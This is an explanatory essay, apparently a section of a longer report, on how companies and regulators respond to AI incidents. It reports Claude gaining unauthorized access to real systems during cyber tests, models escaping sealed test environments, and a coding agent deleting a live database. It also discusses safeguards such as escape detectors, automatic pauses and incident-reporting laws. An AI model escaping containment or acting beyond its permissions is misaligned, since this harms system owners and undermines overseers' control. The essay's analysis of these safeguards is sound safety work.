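In December 2025, a disruption affected an Amazon service that shows cloud customers their costs. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that engineers had let Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes. Amazon blames misconfigured access controls, which it says could have caused the same problem with any tool. It also says the disruption affected only one service in one of its 39 regions. Amazon responded by requiring a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems. This review is a sensible safeguard whichever account is right, though a busy colleague can approve a request without reading it.

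Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour outage that kept customers from checking out. An internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon says only one incident involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki. The company updated its guidance.

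Accounts conflict on what else Amazon changed. The Decoder, citing an email and a briefing obtained by the Financial Times, reports that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies adding approval requirements for engineers who use AI. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a temporary program to add "controlled friction" to changes in about 335 critical systems. Amazon's denial could still be accurate if that program covered all code, including code written without AI.

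Amazon doesn't seem to have said publicly what followed the 90 days, but it remained enthusiastic about AI. In October, Terkowitz published a memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (2026), urging the company's software engineers to use AI in their daily work as soon as possible. People can use a tool more and still check it carefully, but one Amazon engineer told Nolan in March that colleagues had come to rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether".

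### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, tests how well new models can break into computer systems. The targets are meant to be simulated, and testers switch off some safeguards to see what a model can do. In July 2026, Anthropic's competitor OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from a sealed test environment. In response, Anthropic searched its own records. On the first day of the search, it found signs that Claude might have reached the internet and stopped all its hacking tests.

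It found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems. A testing partner's environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Separately, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude had taken unauthorized actions in tests where AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that this access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

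Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what the company changed in August. Before July, the company had relied largely on a single safeguard, the configuration of the test environment, and generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. When it resumed testing, it required its partners to block internet access by default and to verify the block before every evaluation. It also built software that detects a model trying to leave a test environment, stops the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

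Those rules covered security tests. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed less serious behavior on real websites, with minimal impact, during other evaluations and everyday use by staff. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut live web access for internal evaluations generally. The behavior suggests that the earlier limit was too narrow, but doesn't show that it failed, because some of the behavior may have happened before August. The new limit is broader but still covers only evaluations. The company had said in August that it monitors most activity after the fact when staff use AI agents day to day.

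### Mandatory incident reports

Anthropic, Amazon and Deloitte mostly chose for themselves what to tell the public. Laws in the European Union and California now require some AI companies to report certain failures to the government.

| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | California's SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who reports | The system's provider | The model's developer | Developers of the largest models |
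| What triggers a report | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | Serious incidents of the same kinds | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, catastrophic harm, or some kinds of deception by a model |
| Who receives it | A national regulator | The EU's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
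| Deadline | Usually 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Start date | Postponed to December 2027 or later | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 |

The duty to report incidents applies only to high-risk AI systems, which include those used for hiring, credit scoring and other sensitive decisions. The rules for these systems were due to apply in August 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The reporting duty will have little practical effect until then.

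Most of the failures described here would probably not trigger any of these duties. Fake references in a consultant's report don't injure anyone, and an online shop is not critical infrastructure. The unauthorized access to real systems comes closest to doing so, and a regulator could argue that it counts as serious harm to property under the EU rules. California's law covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

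Requiring companies to report only serious incidents keeps regulators from receiving too many trivial reports. But regulators then learn of a problem only after it has caused serious harm, even though a milder version may have appeared months earlier. The company also decides first whether an incident must be reported, and it has reasons to decide that it doesn't.

California exempts the reports from public records requests, but its Office of Emergency Services is due to publish anonymized summaries every year from 2027. Confidentiality protects security details and may make companies more candid, but it also limits what others can learn. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed an incident publicly. If OpenAI had only filed a confidential report, Anthropic might not have looked until the next annual summary, or at all.

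The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a public record of AI incidents that relies on published news rather than company filings, so it can't include incidents the news hasn't covered. For example, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dated September 1, places the incidents between April and July. Eight days later, Anthropic disclosed another one from January.

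### Independent investigation

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from both the airlines and the regulator, investigates aviation accidents. It examines the wreckage and records, determines a probable cause and recommends changes. The Board can't order anyone to adopt its recommendations, but the Secretary of Transportation must respond to them within 90 days, so the department can't ignore one without making a public decision.

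Anthropic voluntarily arranged for an outside review by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. While assembling records for METR in August, before the review began, staff found a set that the search had missed and that included the January incident. They then scanned about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

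Companies can choose whether to invite a reviewer. In *Watchdog says it can't investigate Deloitte over use of AI*, Brake (2026) reports that a Canadian watchdog said it couldn't investigate the healthcare report, and that Deloitte had helped draft the government's response to journalists' findings. The government, as the buyer, had its own embarrassment to limit, so it was not a neutral judge of Deloitte.

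An independent body would be most useful in a dispute like the one over Amazon, where the company, the Financial Times and unnamed engineers disagree about how much AI contributed, and outsiders can't see the system logs. An investigator with both versions of the internal document and the records of each change could probably settle the question. If AI was a minor factor, rules aimed at AI-written code would be the wrong response.

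Investigations have their own limits. Someone has to define which incidents warrant one, and investigators have to compete with AI companies for technical staff. Investigations also take time, so a report published 18 months after an AI accident may describe a model that nobody uses anymore.

### Near misses

On December 1, 1974, a TWA jet hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. The pilots had descended too early after misunderstanding their clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

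The accident helped lead to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and hazards to NASA, which removes the names and sends out warnings. NASA has no power to punish anyone, and the regulator generally waives penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days.

An equivalent for AI could collect cases such as an engineer stopping an agent (an AI system that takes actions as well as producing text) just before it deletes a customer database. Some companies already study such cases internally. Amazon says it reviews incidents "irrespective of customer impact", which is good practice, but internal reviews don't warn other companies, which are left in TWA's position. In October, Anthropic disclosed behavior that had minimal impact, which is closer to what aviation does, except that Anthropic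 chose what to publish.

Companies may hesitate to send reports to an outside body if they could help a competitor or a plaintiff, so legal protection would probably matter as much as it does for pilots. Reports can also expose weaknesses in other organizations' systems, which is partly why Anthropic withheld the names of those affected. Volume is another difficulty. The first stage of Anthropic's scan of 481 million records flagged 9.2 million, far too many for people to read, so the company had Claude review them. A reporting system for AI would need similar filtering, and someone would have to check that the filter was accurate.

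Like other incident counts, the number of near-miss reports can't show whether AI is getting safer. The reports are useful for finding new kinds of failure, but how often those failures happen has to be measured another way.

### Hard limits on high-stakes actions

Some agent actions can do damage before anyone can report them. Nolan describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website. Grigorev had let the agent make changes without his approval, an option that saves time. Because of a setup mistake on his new laptop, the agent treated the live site as safe to delete and erased years of course data. Amazon's support staff helped him recover the data.

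An instruction never to delete live data would probably not have helped, because the agent had misidentified what was live. A limit on the database itself would have helped. For example, the database could block every deletion until a second person approves it, or keep deleted data for a week before erasing it. Such a limit works the same way whether an agent, an employee or an intruder sends the command.

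OpenAI has added a limit for cases where it isn't obvious in advance which action is dangerous. Fortune (2026) reports that its new system alerts staff to worrying activity by a model and automatically pauses the activity if they can't resolve the alert within 30 minutes. The pause takes effect even if nobody reads the alert, so it would have worked on the morning when Knight Capital's staff overlooked 97 emails. But 30 minutes is a long time for fast software, and at the rate Knight was losing money, it would have lost about $300 million before the pause.

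Limits fail when the list of dangerous actions is incomplete or when people weaken the limits for convenience. An engineer who has to approve 50 harmless deletions a day will learn to click "yes", as Citigroup's trader did with warnings. A regulator could require hard limits for a short list of actions, such as erasing records or moving large sums, and require companies to check those limits every few months by trying the forbidden actions on a copy of the system. The checks matter because a limit that people believe is in place may be missing. In Anthropic's July incidents, the model's tests were supposed to have no internet access, and the model had been told that they had none, but the access had not been blocked.

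### Scheduled retesting

A company can retest an AI tool without waiting for a failure, as banks do in model risk management. It repeats its tests on fixed dates and whenever it changes the model, the model's instructions or the systems the model can reach. If results worsen, it returns to the earlier version or restricts what the tool may do.

Retests are more likely to find problems that occur often. In AISI's tests, Claude took unauthorized actions in nine of 43 runs. At that rate, ten more runs would have about a 90% chance of exposing the problem. The three incidents Anthropic found in July came from about 141,000 records. If each record was a single run, the rate was about one in 47,000, and even 1,000 new runs would have only about a 2% chance of showing an incident. Retesting therefore works well for common problems, but finding rare ones requires monitoring during actual use.

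Tests must also measure the right thing. Nolan cites a METR study in which human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI coding solutions that a prominent automated test had passed. A company could run such a test after every update and still release poor code.

In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to the environments it uses to train models for about a month, because it was adding environments faster than it could check them. It flagged over 10% as flawed and required each repaired environment to pass a new review. But the company says human reviewers sometimes dismissed its automated flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. Anthropic is making flags harder to dismiss. A second person could also recheck a sample of the dismissed flags.

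### Would a limited accident bring lasting safeguards?

Some people who worry about advanced AI expect safeguards to follow a "warning shot", an accident serious enough to frighten governments but limited enough to recover from. There is some historical support for this. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs work, and that requirement is still in force. Stock exchanges still use the price bands they adopted after the Flash Crash. In July 2026, one company's disclosure led another to halt a whole category of tests within days.

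A common reply is that attention fades, as it did at the drug companies Haunschild and colleagues studied. The planned 90-day limit on Amazon's program isn't necessarily a weakness, since the program was meant to slow changes while the company strengthened longer-term safeguards. An open-ended slowdown might have lost support anyway. The program will have had a lasting effect only if the company finished those safeguards.

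Another reply is that companies fix the thing that broke. Before the July incidents, Anthropic had spent months strengthening its security, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. This work focused on other parts of the company's operations, and Anthropic acknowledges that it missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

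The third reply is that competition discourages companies from adopting safeguards alone. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are slowing or pausing some work, but that "neither is stopping". Suppose a safeguard costs a company $10 million a year and lowers its yearly chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. If an accident would cost the company $500 million and everyone else $2 billion, the safeguard saves the company $5 million a year on average and others $20 million. The total savings exceed the cost, but a company that pays for the safeguard alone is $5 million a year worse off than a rival that doesn't. Anthropic makes a related argument when it calls for a verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together.

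The competition argument explains why the 1962 law and the price bands outlasted most voluntary promises. They apply to every drug company and every exchange, so none gains an advantage by dropping them, and a regulator would notice if one tried. By contrast, Amazon or Anthropic could reverse its changes next year without breaking a law, and outsiders might not find out.

People also have to agree on what caused an accident before it can lead to a good rule. If a model kills people by sabotaging a hospital's computers, the AI company may blame the hospital's settings and the hospital may blame the model, just as Amazon and its critics disagree about what caused the outages. Lawmakers who can't tell who is right may do nothing or regulate the wrong thing. Independent investigators would make a good rule more likely.

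On this evidence, a limited AI accident would probably bring quick, strict measures at the company responsible. Lasting rules for the whole industry seem less certain, and would depend on lawmakers acting while the accident was still in the news. Lawmakers could make such rules more likely by drafting them in advance. Citigroup had used a basket limit in New York for years, which helped it add one in London within 11 days of its accident.

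### The cost of overreacting

Rules that governments or companies adopt hastily out of fear can cost more than they save. For example, suppose the approval requirement that Amazon denies having introduced had a senior engineer, at $150 an hour, spend 15 minutes reviewing each AI-assisted change. Suppose the engineer caught 39% of the serious defects, the rate at which programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues found and fixed theirs, and that one change in 10,000 would cause an outage.

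| Cost of an outage | Average saving per review | Cost of a review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100,000 | $3.90 | $37.50 |
| $1 million | $39 | $37.50 |
| $10 million | $390 | $37.50 |

Under these assumptions, the review clearly costs more than it saves for minor systems, about breaks even in the middle row, and saves many times its cost for the most critical systems. Requiring it for all AI-assisted code would be excessive, but requiring it for a few hundred critical systems, as Amazon's temporary program reportedly did, could be well worth the cost.

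Caution can also limit what a company learns about its own tools. Anthropic learned less about what its new models could do while its security tests were paused. Cutting web access has a similar effect, because a test without it can't fully show how an agent will behave online. Under the company's August rules, partners can seek an exception for an evaluation that needs the internet, and Anthropic will consider whether it can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of bounds.

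In *Get the foundation right*, Moore (2026) reports that Matt Garman, who heads Amazon Web Services, argues that AI safety can't rely on an "emergency brake" and that companies should be bold in deploying AI. His company sells AI services, so it benefits from bold customers. He is right that a brake alone is a poor safety plan, because someone has to notice the danger in time to use it. But good brakes also help companies be bold, because a company that can reverse an agent's mistakes can let it do more without supervision.

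### Lessons that outlast a model

AI models change much faster than drugs or aircraft, so some of what an organization learns from a failure soon no longer applies. Terkowitz predicts in a memo that any definition of good AI-powered engineering written in late 2026 will look outdated within a year, so Amazon's new description of the engineer's role focuses on results. A lawyer who learned in 2023 that chatbots invent whole cases now has to watch for real cases with invented holdings. A company that banned a model after an accident might still be enforcing the ban after the supplier has withdrawn the model.

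The four incidents Anthropic disclosed by September suggest that lessons about the test setup stay useful longer than lessons about a particular model. The incidents involved four different models, from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January to Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model, so anything specific to the January model's behavior might have been useless by July. But all four happened in evaluations built by the same partner and wrongly connected to the internet. If someone had found that mistake in January and started checking the connection before every test, that check would have protected against all the later models.

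Checks that a test environment is sealed need to be repeated, because a block that held one model may not hold a more capable one. OpenAI's models got out of a properly sealed environment through a flaw nobody knew about. Anthropic now asks its partners to have each model they test try to break out of the test environment, under close supervision and without internet access, before the real evaluation begins.
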